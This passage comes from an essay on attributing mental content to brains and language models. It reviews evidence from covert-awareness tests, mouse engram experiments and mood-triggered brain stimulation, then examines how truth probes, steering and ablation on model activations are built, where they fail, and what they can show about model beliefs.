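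A question about the patient's father's name mentions neither tennis nor his home, so its last word can't explain which pattern appears. The right pattern depends on a fact about his family and on a code that the researchers have just explained. He could also have given the other answer, so the pattern is evidence of a choice. Someone who guesses has a 1 in 32 chance of getting five such questions right in a row. The objections are more serious for patients who only did the imagery tasks.

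### How often do unresponsive patients answer?

In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (2024), Bodien, Allanson and colleagues collected results for 353 adults from six centres. Of the 241 patients who didn't follow commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) followed them on fMRI or on EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp.

Only 28 of the 60 patients had a diagnosis of coma or vegetative state, and the test overturned the judgment that they were unaware. The other 32 had already shown some sign of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. The test revealed that they could also understand a request and act on it, which doctors had not recognized.

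Doctors can infer much less from a negative result than from a positive one. Of the 112 patients who did follow commands or speak intelligibly at the bedside, only 43 (38%) responded on fMRI or EEG. The tasks require minutes of sustained concentration, and the researchers set strict criteria to avoid false positives. The fMRI and EEG results also hardly agreed, and the share of unresponsive patients who passed ranged from 2% to 45% between centres.

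If the test misses so many capable patients, the true proportion among the unresponsive could be well above 25%. Bodien and colleagues don't estimate it, but a simple formula shows what it depends on. Let $q$ be the share of unresponsive patients who test positive, $s$ the share of capable patients whom the test detects, and $f$ the share of incapable patients who test positive by mistake. The share who can really follow commands is then

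$$\pi = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

With $q = 0.249$ and $s = 0.384$, this gives 65% if the false-positive rate $f$ is zero, 60% if it is 5%, and 27% if it is 20%. These figures are rough because the test may not detect capable patients equally well in both groups, but they show that the estimate depends heavily on the false-positive rate.

In *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) rebuilt ten published methods for detecting command-following from EEG and ran them on recordings of patients who had not been asked to do anything. Seven methods each found a response in at most 6.9% of patients, but the other three did so in 14 to 23%. Repeating a test produced more false positives. One of the three methods gave at least one positive result for 14% of patients after one run and for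 63% after seven.

The method with the highest rate dates from 2011, and Bodien and colleagues list it among the methods their centres had tried on healthy volunteers. It treated several estimates from the same command as independent evidence. After Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected this, the method found a response in only 0.8% of new patients who had received no commands. It still found one in 93% of sessions in which stroke patients alternated between imagining a movement and resting.

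Gorenshtein and colleagues don't claim that the original studies misjudged their patients. Their recordings contained no commands, so they can't show how often a patient who hears a command without following it would test positive. They also found that the corrected method rarely distinguished imagined movements of the left hand from imagined movements of the right. A positive result may therefore show that a patient is doing something in response to the request, without showing that the patient is doing what the researchers asked.

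Specialists still define covert awareness by what the patient can do. Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus on covert awareness*, surveyed 96 experts, 75 of whom completed both rounds. The experts agreed to use the term "covert awareness" for patients who can't communicate by speech or gesture but may be able to follow commands or communicate "by modulating their own neural activity". This definition treats brain activity as something close to an action. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* (2019) also distinguishes these patients from those whose brains process language but who show no further evidence of conscious processing.

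Better observation of behaviour can lead to the same kind of correction. *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients* (2025) used software to find small movements that examiners can miss. A tiny mouth movement made on request supports the same attribution as a response in the scanner, for the same reason.

The attribution also helps with prediction. *Towards the use of functional near-infrared spectroscopy as an assessment tool* (2026) reports that a study using light to measure changes in blood oxygen found covert awareness in 7 of 50 unresponsive patients, and that those seven were more likely to have a favourable outcome. Before such tests existed, assuming that a patient understood nothing may have worked well enough for staff. Like the user who always asks for the Dutch capital in the same words, they had never tested their assumption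 in a way that would have revealed the mistake.

### A fear of the wrong box

In 2013, Steve Ramirez and colleagues made mice afraid of a place where nothing bad had happened to them. Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu (2014), in *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*, describe this as creating a false memory. (An engram is the physical trace of a memory.) The experiment had three stages:

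1. The mice explored a harmless box, A. Neurons that have recently been active switch on a gene called *c-fos*, and in these genetically modified mice the gene also started production of a light-sensitive protein. This tagged the cells that were active in A. At other times, a drug in the mice's food prevented tagging.
2. In a different box, B, the researchers gave the mice electric shocks while shining light into the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, to make the tagged cells there fire.
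3. They put the mice back into A, without the light. The mice froze, as mice do when they are afraid. In a third box, C, they froze much less.

This is similar to the engineer's swaps in the travel assistant, except that she can copy activations exactly, whereas the light makes the tagged cells fire without reproducing their timing in A.

The tagged cells alone don't show any connection to box A or to danger. Ramirez and colleagues knew that the cells had something to do with A because the mice had been there during tagging. They inferred what the mice had learned from where they froze afterwards. If the mice had frozen equally in all the boxes, the researchers would naturally have concluded that the mice had become more fearful in general. They could call the memory false only because they knew that nobody had shocked the mice in A.

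*Catching the engram* (2012) describes an earlier experiment in which Garner and colleagues also tagged neurons active in box A, but reactivated them with a drug instead of light while shocking the mice in box B. These mice later froze only when they were both in B and given the drug, and the conclusion was that they had a hybrid memory of both places. The two groups of researchers did much the same thing to the mice, but attributed different contents because the mice froze under different conditions.

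The two techniques may account for the difference. *Role of Immediate-Early Genes in Synaptic Plasticity and Neuronal Ensembles* (2016) points out that the drug reactivated tagged cells throughout the brain, while the light reactivated only those in one part of the hippocampus. It also says that nobody knows whether either method brings back the same content as natural recall.

Freezing is limited evidence for a memory. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* (2017) lists many brain areas, from the amygdala to the motor cortex, whose stimulation makes rodents freeze, and some of these routes may not involve memory. Before the false-memory experiment, Liu and colleagues tagged cells in the dentate gyrus during fear training and later made the mice freeze by reactivating those cells with light (*Neurophotonics Approaches for the Study of Pattern Separation*, 2020). In principle, the light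 could have caused the freezing without bringing back a memory. This objection is less convincing for the mice in box A, because they froze in response to the box itself, with no light during the test.

But a mouse might freeze because it remembers a shock in A, because it expects one, or because A has become unpleasant to it, and freezing doesn't distinguish between these mental states. Kasama, Moriya and colleagues (2022) use the term "false memory" even more loosely in *Formation of False Context Fear Memory Is Regulated by Hypothalamic Corticotropin-Releasing Factor*. They shocked mice in one chamber and put them in a new one three hours later. The mice froze more than others that hadn't been shocked, and Kasama and colleagues call this a false fear memory, although they hadn't reactivated any tagged cells. The mice could also have frozen because they were still on edge. Ramirez and colleagues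 have a better case because their mice froze in A and much less in C.

Behaviour had already shown that mice learn to associate places with shocks. The experiment added an explanation by identifying cells whose activity can substitute for being in A while a mouse learns this association. It is unclear how far the explanation extends to other memories. According to *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (2026), the main principles in this field come almost entirely from experiments with unpleasant experiences.

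### Stimulation when symptoms are severe

Van Dijk and colleagues mention treatment as one use of a biophysical account, and depression is a good example. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that deliver electrical pulses, which doctors usually set in advance and adjust at appointments. *Biomarkers* (2024), a review of such treatments, contrasts this with *closed-loop* stimulation, in which the device adjusts the pulses in response to a signal that reflects the patient's condition.

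In 2021, Katherine Scangos and colleagues reported on a patient for whom they had built such a system. *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders* (2025) describes how they placed temporary electrodes in several brain areas involved in depression and compared the recordings with the severity of her symptoms. The strength of fast (gamma) waves in both amygdalae was enough to detect when her symptoms were severe. Recordings from a permanent implant then confirmed this with 87% accuracy. Gamma strength also accounted for 65% of the variation in her scores on a standard depression scale (a correlation of about 0.8).

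When the device detected the marker, it stimulated a different area, the ventral capsule and ventral striatum. Her depression improved quickly and the improvement lasted. But even if the stimulation caused this, that wouldn't show that gamma waves in the amygdala cause depression. They could just be a sign that her symptoms are severe, which is enough for the device to time the stimulation.

One patient can show that such a marker exists in at least one brain and that a device can act on it. Her improvement is weaker evidence that the treatment works, because depression often changes on its own and patients who expect to get better sometimes do. Switching the stimulation on and off without telling her would help separate these explanations. Testing whether the marker made any difference would still require comparing triggered stimulation with the same amount given at random times. Her marker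 may also be of no use for other patients.

Trials of conventional stimulation for depression give reason for caution. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* (2026) reports that 10 of 25 patients improved significantly in one trial. In another, over 80% responded within six months, but the patients knew the stimulation was on. Two large trials ended early because interim results showed no significant difference between active stimulation and a control condition. The review suggests that patients need different targets and settings, and that devices should ideally stimulate only when the patient's condition requires it. That may be right, but stimulation might also have little effect beyond that of patients' expectations.

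More recent work has mostly looked for other markers. *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* (2024) describes three patients with severe depression whose symptoms were milder when slow activity in prefrontal areas was weaker and fast activity stronger. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (2026) reports on 26 patients with electrodes in other areas, including the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, deep in the forebrain. The strength of slower (theta) waves there before treatment predicted how well patients were doing 3, 6 and 12 months later. These results show that markers can track or predict symptoms in more than one person, but not that triggering stimulation with a marker works better than stimulating continuously. Gill, Schneiders and colleagues (2023) also tried the closed-loop approach for another condition in *A pilot study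 of closed-loop neuromodulation for treatment-resistant post-traumatic stress disorder*.

Theta waves also tracked brief states of anxiety in the 26 patients, so a device that responded to them might stimulate a patient who was only nervous about a dentist's appointment. To find out which state a marker indicates, researchers have to compare it with what patients say and do, as Scangos and colleagues did when they looked for one. If their patient felt well on a day when her gamma waves were strong, they would presumably count this as a detector error rather than tell her that she was severely depressed. They might reconsider if she regularly relapsed after such days. The marker would then be a useful warning, but still because it predicted how she later felt.

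## How activation patterns that correlate with content are found

Researchers look for content in language models much as Scangos and colleagues looked for a marker of their patient's depression. The researchers give a model many texts whose content they know, record the activations, and train a probe (a small classifier) to predict some property of each text from the activations alone. In many of these studies, that property is truth, because believing something means taking it to be true. If a model has beliefs, its activations might differ between statements it takes to be true and statements it takes to be false.

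### From labelled sentences to a direction

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used 6,084 short sentences on six topics. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect statements and label them true or false. For most topics, Azaria and Mitchell started from a table of facts. One row gave them the true sentence that the atomic number of hydrogen is 1, and a value from another row gave them the false sentence that it is 34.
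2. Give the model one statement at a time and record the activations of one layer at the last token. A token's vector only receives information from that token and earlier ones, so the last vector is the only one that can reflect the whole sentence. In the two models they used, it consists of 4,096 numbers.
3. Fit the probe. The simplest kind calculates

$$p(\text{true}\mid h) = \sigma(w\cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

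   where $h$ is the vector of activations. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the probabilities are close to the labels.
4. Test the probe on statements it wasn't trained on, preferably about a new topic.

The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe classifies a statement by how far its activations lie along that direction. Azaria and Mitchell used a small neural network as their probe, but most later researchers use the linear formula. A more flexible probe, like a flexible translation between causal models, might compute the answer itself.

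Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, the average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b, an early open model from Facebook, and 83% for its successor Llama 2. Guessing gives 50%. The same classifier trained on sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model, reached only 54%. The wording of the sentences therefore didn't indicate the answer, at least not in a form that BERT's vectors capture.

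### A probe that learns the wrong property

Suppose the engineer trains a probe on a layer with two neurons. The first neuron's activation is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second neuron's is 3 for statements without a negation and −3 for statements with one. She trains the probe on two statements about the Netherlands and tests it on two about Japan. If all weights start at zero, $w$ grows along the line through the two training points and might eventually reach (0.5, 1.5), with $b = 0$.

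| Statement | Used for | Label | $h$ | $w\cdot h$ | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam is in the Netherlands. | training | true | (1, 3) | 5 | 99.3% |
| Amsterdam is not in the Netherlands. | training | false | (−1, −3) | −5 | 0.7% |
| Amsterdam is in Japan. | test | false | (−1, 3) | 4 | 98.2% |
| Amsterdam is not in Japan. | test | true | (1, −3) | −4 | 1.8% |

The probe is right about both training statements but confidently wrong about both test statements, because it has learned to detect the absence of negation. The first neuron tracked whether a statement was true, but the second differed three times as much between the two training statements and so got three times the weight. If she trains on all four statements, the effect of negation cancels out. The true statements have an average of (1, 0) and the false ones an average of (−1, 0), so the line between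 the averages follows the first neuron alone.

Levinstein and Herrmann ran into this problem with contrast-consistent search, a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It trains a probe on pairs made up of a statement and its negation, so that the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is close to 0. A probe that tracks truth meets these conditions, but so does one that gives 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it. At the last layer of a Llama model with 33 billion parameters, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 97% and negated ones 4%, and it classified sentences correctly as true or false 55% of the time. Burns and colleagues had foreseen this risk and tried to remove the difference in grammatical form by subtracting the average activation of the affirmative sentences from each affirmative one, and likewise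 for the negated sentences, but this didn't help here.

### What each check rules out

A probe with enough weights can also memorise its training examples without finding any pattern in them. To measure this, researchers train the same probe on the same activations with randomly assigned labels, which they call a *control task*. The probe's *selectivity* is the difference between the two results:

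$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Azaria and Mitchell made this kind of comparison by shuffling their labels. Their classifier fitted 86.4% of the real training labels and 62.5% of the shuffled ones, a selectivity of 23.9 percentage points. They compared accuracy on the training statements because nothing could predict a random label for a new statement. A classifier that memorised every label would score 100% both times and have a selectivity of zero.

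High selectivity doesn't show that a probe has learned the right property. The engineer's negation probe could easily have high selectivity, because the presence of "not" is a real pattern in the activations. Testing on new topics would reveal whether a probe had only learned which cities are in which countries, but it wouldn't reveal a reliance on negation if true and false statements differed in the same way in every topic. Testing on negated statements would reveal that reliance, but not other mistakes. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that "true and commonly believed" and "true and easily verified online" would fit the usual test sentences as well as "true" does. Better data can rule out some of these alternatives, but not all of them, because people must be sure whether a sentence is true in order to label it.

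### The search for a truth direction

Azaria and Mitchell's sentences contained hardly any negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt their method, the probes classified 81 to 83% of statements about scientific facts correctly, but only 37 to 41% of negated ones. Adding the affirmative versions and some negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated statements to between 53 and 60%.

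Unlike the engineer's probe, these probes can't have learned "contains no negation", because nearly all their original training sentences contained no negation. They must have learned something that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences and tends to correlate with falsehood in negated ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggest "close association" as one possibility. Paris and France are closely associated, so "Paris is in France" is true and "Paris is not in France" is false.

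Marks and Tegmark used simple, uncontroversial statements and trained some probes on statements together with their opposites. One training set contained only claims that one number is larger or smaller than another. In the two larger Llama 2 models, probes trained on these claims classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words as true or false with over 95% accuracy. The two kinds of statement share neither topic nor sentence structure, so the probes probably used truth or something very close to it.

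The truth probes detected more than how probable a sentence was. True sentences are often more probable than false ones, but after "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though it makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text, and on sentences like this one, these probes did worse than chance at picking out the true ones. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from what is commonly believed.

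Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure on negation with two directions. They approximate the activations for a statement by

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average for statements of the same topic and form, $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The other direction, $t_P$, points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

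This shows what goes wrong when one trains a probe on affirmative statements only. True and false affirmative statements differ by $2(t_G + t_P)$, so a probe that follows the difference between their averages will look along $t_G + t_P$. Negated statements differ by $2(t_G - t_P)$. Along the probe's direction, true negated statements are therefore ahead of false ones by an amount proportional to

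$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$$

If $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, the probe also works on negated statements. If they are equally long, the probe is useless on negated statements, and if $t_P$ is longer, it ranks them in the wrong order.

Bürger and colleagues trained on both kinds of statement, which let them estimate $t_G$ separately. $t_G$ achieved an AUROC of 0.98, so a randomly chosen true statement scored higher than a randomly chosen false one 98% of the time. It also worked for German sentences and for statements joined by "and" or "or", although the training data contained neither. They found the same two directions in models from several companies.

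But they looked at only one layer of each model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) probed all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On the negated versions, their AUROC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, meaning they scored the false statement above the true one in nearly every pair. In the middle layers, the probes did well on both kinds of statement.

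The formula above predicts this change from the relative strength of the two directions. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and $t_G$ for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had chosen for a closely related model, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers $t_G$ accounted for more than $t_P$. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional pattern is a stage in the model's processing. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar change in one of their models, where city statements and their negations separated in opposite directions in early layers and in the same direction later. But Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed even in late layers, so the choice of layer can't fully explain their result. Their sentences were less uniform and some were ambiguous, which may have contributed.

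Poulis and colleagues also found limits that better training data may not remove. For statements that require several steps of arithmetic, such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13", truth directions appeared in later layers and were less consistent between layers. Telling the model to judge whether a statement is correct also changed the direction. So a probe that works for "Paris is in France" may not work for a statement that requires calculation.

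*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes one way a model trained to predict text could develop a truth direction. If true statements tend to occur near other true statements, a model can predict the next one better by tracking whether the text has been accurate so far. A one-layer transformer trained on such data first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true statements from false ones along a line, which improved its predictions. This supports Levinstein and Herrmann's reply to Shanahan that tracking the truth could help a model predict words. But a model could get some of the same benefit by tracking what kind of author is writing, so learning to predict text doesn't favour tracking truth alone.

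### Black and white, or mine and yours

All these studies used labels that people find natural, but the network may organise the same information differently. The best-known example comes from Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs on a grid. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without showing it the board. They could recover the positions of the discs from its activations, but they needed non-linear probes when they labelled each square black, white or empty. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes worked when they instead labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move.

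A little algebra shows how the labels can make this difference. For an occupied square, let $m$ be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be 1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. The disc is black when $m$ and $t$ are equal, and white when they differ. A linear probe that has access to $m$ and $t$ gives each case the score $w_1 m + w_2 t + b$. The scores for the two ways of being black add up to

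$$(w_1 + w_2 + b) + (-w_1 - w_2 + b) = 2b$$

The scores for the two ways of being white also add up to $2b$, so the probe can't give both black cases a positive score and both white cases a negative one. If a network stores ownership and whose turn it is, but not colour, a linear probe for colour will fail even though the network has all the information about the board. Storing ownership also suits the game, because a legal move traps the opponent's discs between one's own, whichever colour one is playing.

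Truth and negation are related in the same way. A simple statement that a city is in a country is true if the two belong together and the statement has no "not", or if they don't belong together and it has one. A layer that stores association and negation but hasn't yet combined them has no linear truth direction that covers both affirmative and negated statements.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, take the Othello case as a warning that researchers may project their own concepts onto a model. The case is also a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from a failed probe, since the researchers may have chosen the wrong labels.

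### Whose belief does the pattern track?

The engineer's earlier question about the user's brother, who thinks the Dutch capital is The Hague, also arises in experiments. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories such as one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, which Noor sees in one version but not in the other. The researchers gave the model, Mistral 7B, a story followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." They labelled the statement twice, by whether Noor would believe it and by whether an all-knowing observer would. If Noor missed the swap, she would reject the statement and the observer would accept it.

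They then trained a probe on each attention head. Many heads predicted the observer's label accurately. Most did no better than chance on Noor's label, but some heads in the middle layers reached over 80%. Tracking only what is in the pitcher can't explain that accuracy, because a head that did so would match Noor's label whenever she saw the swap and contradict it whenever she didn't, which gives 50% if the two versions are equally common.

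Zhu and colleagues interpret the observer's label as the model's own belief. But the story alone determines this label, so it would be the same for a model that always answered "oat milk". The accurate probes therefore found patterns that correlate with a fact stated in the text, and the probes for Noor's label found patterns that correlate with a character's mental state. Neither result shows what the model itself believes about the pitcher.

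To find a pattern that correlates with a state of the model, one needs labels that depend on the model. One could, for example, train the probe to predict the degree of belief that Smolin and Wilder's method infers from a model's answers. In practice, such labels differ from labels based on the facts only where the model is wrong. If the model gets 98% of the statements right, the two sets of labels differ for only 2% of them, and it is hard to tell from a probe's accuracy which property it has learned. Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose statements that their models very probably knew, which keeps the data clean but leaves very few statements that the models get wrong.

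The title of Azaria and Mitchell's paper goes beyond their evidence for the same reason. A model that lies has to believe that what it writes is false. They also tested their probes on 245 sentences written by OPT, which people labeled after looking up the facts. The probe on the best layer was 64% accurate, or 71% after they raised the threshold for "true". This is some evidence that activations can reveal errors, but it doesn't show that the model believed its false sentences were false.

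Patterns that track the story or Noor's beliefs are only indirect evidence about which mental states to attribute to the model. When Mistral was asked what characters like Noor believed, it was right 95% of the time if they had seen the change and 33% of the time if they hadn't. So it usually answered as if Noor knew about the almond milk, although some of its heads carried good information that she didn't. Someone who saw only the probe results might credit the model with understanding Noor's mistake and would then predict its answers badly. The probe results do show that the model has information it might use with a different prompt or after more training.

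Even the claim that these heads track Noor's belief needs checking, because the two versions of the story differ in whether she "sees" or "does not see" the swap. A probe could combine this wording with what is in the pitcher, and it would then fail when something else determines what a character knows. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe Tomer Ullman's variation on a well-known test about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". He made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often still predicted that the label would mislead her. Similar stories would be a good test for the probes.

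### Calibration or a circle?

All these labels come from people who already attribute content, since they have to know what the sentences mean and which are true. To label Noor's belief, they take the intentional stance towards her and ask what someone who missed the swap would think. They also make assumptions about the model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose accuracy as one of four standards for calling an internal state belief-like, and they would test it on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs. They compare this to Davidson's principle of charity, according to which an interpreter of an unknown language has to start by assuming that its speakers are mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining.

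Van Dijk and colleagues invite pragmatists to look for activation patterns that correlate with mental content, but this search relies on the practice it is supposed to illuminate, which is attributing content. This isn't necessarily a problem. Before people had thermometers, they had to rely on their sense of warm and cold, but thermometers don't just measure people's opinions about temperature. People used them to correct their earlier judgements. A deep cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer, but a thermometer shows that its temperature hardly changes.

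Probes resemble thermometers in some of these respects. The labels don't dictate the result, since linear probes for the Othello board failed with one set of labels and worked with another. A probe can also work far beyond the examples used to calibrate it, as when training on numbers carried over to Spanish vocabulary. Cases in which a probe has led people to correct its labels are harder to find. If the engineer's probe classified "Amsterdam is in Japan" as true, she would conclude that the probe was wrong, much as Scangos and colleagues would have trusted their patient's report over the detector. She would need other evidence, such as the model's behaviour in related conversations, before she trusted the probe over the label.

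Whether the reasoning is circular depends on the conclusion. People need to know some geography to label statements as "true", but they don't need to assume that the model believes anything, so they can use the labels to show that activations carry information about truth. It would be circular to argue that the model has beliefs because the probe's outputs match the labels, if researchers chose the statements and interpreted the probe by assuming that the model believes the obvious truths. Friedman and Duede add that the model might merely *accept* these statements, as a lawyer may act on the assumption that her client is innocent without believing it. Acceptance changes with what is at stake, whereas belief should change only with the evidence. A probe trained on true and false sentences can't distinguish belief from acceptance, because both would fit the same labels.

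Calibration also has a practical limit. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that we would most like to use probes on statements whose truth we don't know, such as the claim that a higher minimum wage increases unemployment. A probe for what is true and a probe for what most people believe could give the same answers on every settled fact and different answers about the minimum wage, just as two thermometers with different liquids can match at the freezing and boiling points of water and differ in between. The engineer would have no label for the minimum wage claim, so she couldn't use it to determine which probe she had built.

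## Testing whether the model uses a pattern, and what the pattern is about

A probe can classify every statement correctly even if the model doesn't use what the probe detects. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, illustrate this with a network that predicts moves in Othello. If the network's activations recorded only the moves so far, a powerful enough probe could learn the rules of the game during its own training and work out which discs are on which squares, even though the network never had. Or the network might keep track of the board in one place while the probe reads a copy that no later layer uses. To rule out such cases, researchers change the pattern and see whether the output changes.

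### Adding a direction or taking it away

Let $v$ be a direction of length 1 in the space of activations, for example the one a truth probe has found. *Steering* adds a multiple of this direction to the activations $h$ at some layer, and *ablation* removes however much of it they contain:

$$\text{steering: } h' = h + \alpha v, \qquad \text{ablation: } h' = h - (v\cdot h)\,v$$

The later layers continue the computation from $h'$. If $v$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $h$ is (5, 10), the activations extend 11 along $v$, because $0.6 \cdot 5 + 0.8 \cdot 10 = 11$. Steering with $\alpha = -4$ gives (2.6, 6.8), which extends 7 along $v$. Ablation gives (−1.6, 1.2), which has no extent along $v$. Neither steering nor ablation changes the part of $h$ at right angles to $v$. Interchange interventions copy activations from another input, so they can only use values that some input produces, whereas steering can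 use any value.

Goldstein and Levinstein report that this kind of test succeeded for Othello. When researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, the network's predictions changed too, even to moves that were illegal on the actual board. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a similar test by Marks and Tegmark, who asked a model whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true or false. They moved the activations from the true side to the false side of the direction they had identified for truth, and checked how the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False" changed. If the answers systematically get worse, the model was probably using the direction.

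A failed intervention is harder to interpret. If ablation changes nothing, the model may not use the direction, or it may have the same information elsewhere. One remedy is to train a new probe on the ablated activations, remove its direction as well, and repeat until no linear probe works. Even then, the model could store the information in a form that only a non-linear probe would find.

### Good for reading, poor for pushing

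Steering can also fail because the best direction for a probe isn't the best one to push along. Suppose two neurons have the activations

$$h_1 = t + n, \qquad h_2 = n$$

where $t$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $n$ is large, varies a lot and has nothing to do with truth. The first neuron alone is a poor guide to truth because $n$ drowns out $t$. But $h_1 - h_2$ is exactly $t$, so the best probe has the weights (1, −1). It needs the second neuron to cancel the noise, although that neuron contains no information about truth. The average true statement and the average false one differ by (2, 0), which is a change in the first neuron only. If later layers read only the first neuron, a push of length 1 in that direction changes what they read by 1. The same push along the probe's direction changes it by only about 0.71 and also disturbs the second neuron, which may matter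 for something else.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, examined a whole series of directions between these two:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the two averages, $\Sigma_W$ describes how activations vary among statements with the same label, and $I$ is the identity matrix. If the variance of $n$ is $\sigma^2$, the formula gives a direction proportional to $(\sigma^2 + \lambda,\, -\sigma^2)$ for the two neurons. This direction approaches the probe's (1, −1) when $\lambda$ is much smaller than $\sigma^2$, and the direction of the difference between the averages when $\lambda$ is much larger.

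They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Because stronger steering has larger effects overall, they chose strengths at which each direction changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept they tried, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference between the averages than the best probe was. Directions between the two sometimes worked better than the plain difference. For sentiment, one of these had a 27 to 56% stronger effect, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when they used matched texts for probing and steering. So if steering along a probe's direction has little effect, that doesn't show that the model ignores truth.

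### What a changed answer leaves open

A large effect can also be misleading, because the intervention may have produced activations the model never normally has. Suppose activations extend 12 along the truth direction for true statements and 8 for false ones. Ablation sets both to 0, far from either value. If the model then makes mistakes, the cause may be the abnormal activations rather than the lost difference between true and false statements. Setting both to the average, 10, removes that difference while staying within the normal range.

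Pushing activations in a straight line can take them outside their normal range even when the numbers look moderate. *belief manifolds and how to steer along them* describes experiments by Sarfati and colleagues, who gave a small Llama model long sequences of random whole numbers and treated its predictions for the next number as its beliefs about where the numbers came from. When they varied one property of the source, the activations followed a curve. A straight line between two points on a curve leaves the curve. On a circle, for instance, the midpoint between two opposite points is the centre, where no normal activation lies. Researchers can steer along the curve instead once they have found it.

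Comparing the result with a push of the same size in a random direction, as Sadeghi and Becker did in another experiment, helps rule out general disruption. It doesn't show that the push changed a belief about the statement in question. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* offers a different explanation, on which steering changes how likely the model takes a concept to be before it considers the text. For a concept $c$ and a text $x$, Bayes' rule gives

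$$\log\frac{P(c\mid x)}{P(\text{not }c\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(c)}{P(\text{not }c)} + \log\frac{P(x\mid c)}{P(x\mid \text{not }c)}$$

Steering would change the first term on the right, and the text supplies the second. The relevant concept could be "this author gets facts wrong". Steering the model towards it might make the model answer "False" about Paris because it is continuing an unreliable author's text, even though its information about Paris hasn't changed. To test whether its belief about Paris has changed, the engineer could steer along the direction only while the model processes the sentence about Paris, then ask it about Paris, about Rome and for travel advice. A changed belief about Paris should affect its answer about Paris and its travel advice, but not its answer about Rome.

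Another result from Sadeghi and Becker fits the idea that steering adds to tendencies the model already has. They asked models factual questions, allowed "I don't know" as an answer, and steered the models towards a direction for "unknown". They separated uncertain errors, which the model repeated in at most two of five further attempts, from confident errors, which it repeated in at least four. Steering turned an extra 18 to 44% of the uncertain errors into abstentions, but only 2 to 5% of the confident ones. A given amount of steering is enough to overturn a weak preference for a wrong answer but not a strong one. Steering rarely produced the right answer, even on questions that the model sometimes got right without it.

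### Four standards for a belief-like state

Since neither probing nor steering is enough by itself, Herrmann and Levinstein combine them with other requirements. A state that counts as belief-like should meet four standards:

- *Accuracy*: what a probe reads from the state is mostly true on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: the readings are roughly consistent with one another and don't depend on the wording. The method also has to work for combinations, so if it measures the model's belief that Paris is in France and that Proust was French, it should measure its belief in both together.
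- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading the state works for different subjects. A direction that meant "true" for cities and "false" for numbers would fail.
- *Use*: the model relies on the state, in a way appropriate to belief, when it determines its output.

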